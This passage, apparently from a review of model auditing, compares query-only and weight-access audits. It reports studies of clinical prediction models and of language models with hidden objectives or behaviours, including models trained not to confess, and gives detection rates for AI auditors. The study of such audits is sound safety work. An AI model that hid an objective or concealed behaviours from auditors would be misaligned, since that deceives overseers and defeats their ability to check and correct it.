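A second test used models trained on data from a real stroke trial. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, report that GPT-6 Astra used queries alone to find a planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. For two neural networks without planted flaws, its description accounted for 94.7% of the variation in their predictions when it worked from queries and 95.1% when it also had the weights. But of the reported problems that could be checked, 60% failed the check, often because the effect was real but small.

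Both studies were about what a model computes, which queries can in principle reveal, rather than how the model computes it. The planted flaws were also large, and the badly predicted subgroups each contained 6% to 13% of the patients, so an auditor was likely to come across them. A flaw confined to a few rare inputs would be much harder to find by querying.

Other comparisons, on language models, have given mixed results. In an auditing game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective. The team that failed could only query the model, but it also lacked the training data, so the game doesn't isolate the value of the weights. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) changed activations directly and often found substantial bias where black-box tests showed little. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and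 colleagues had an AI investigator examine 56 models with hidden behaviours. The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using only chat and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, which needed no internal access. Tools that used activations raised its success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on the models trained most strongly not to confess.
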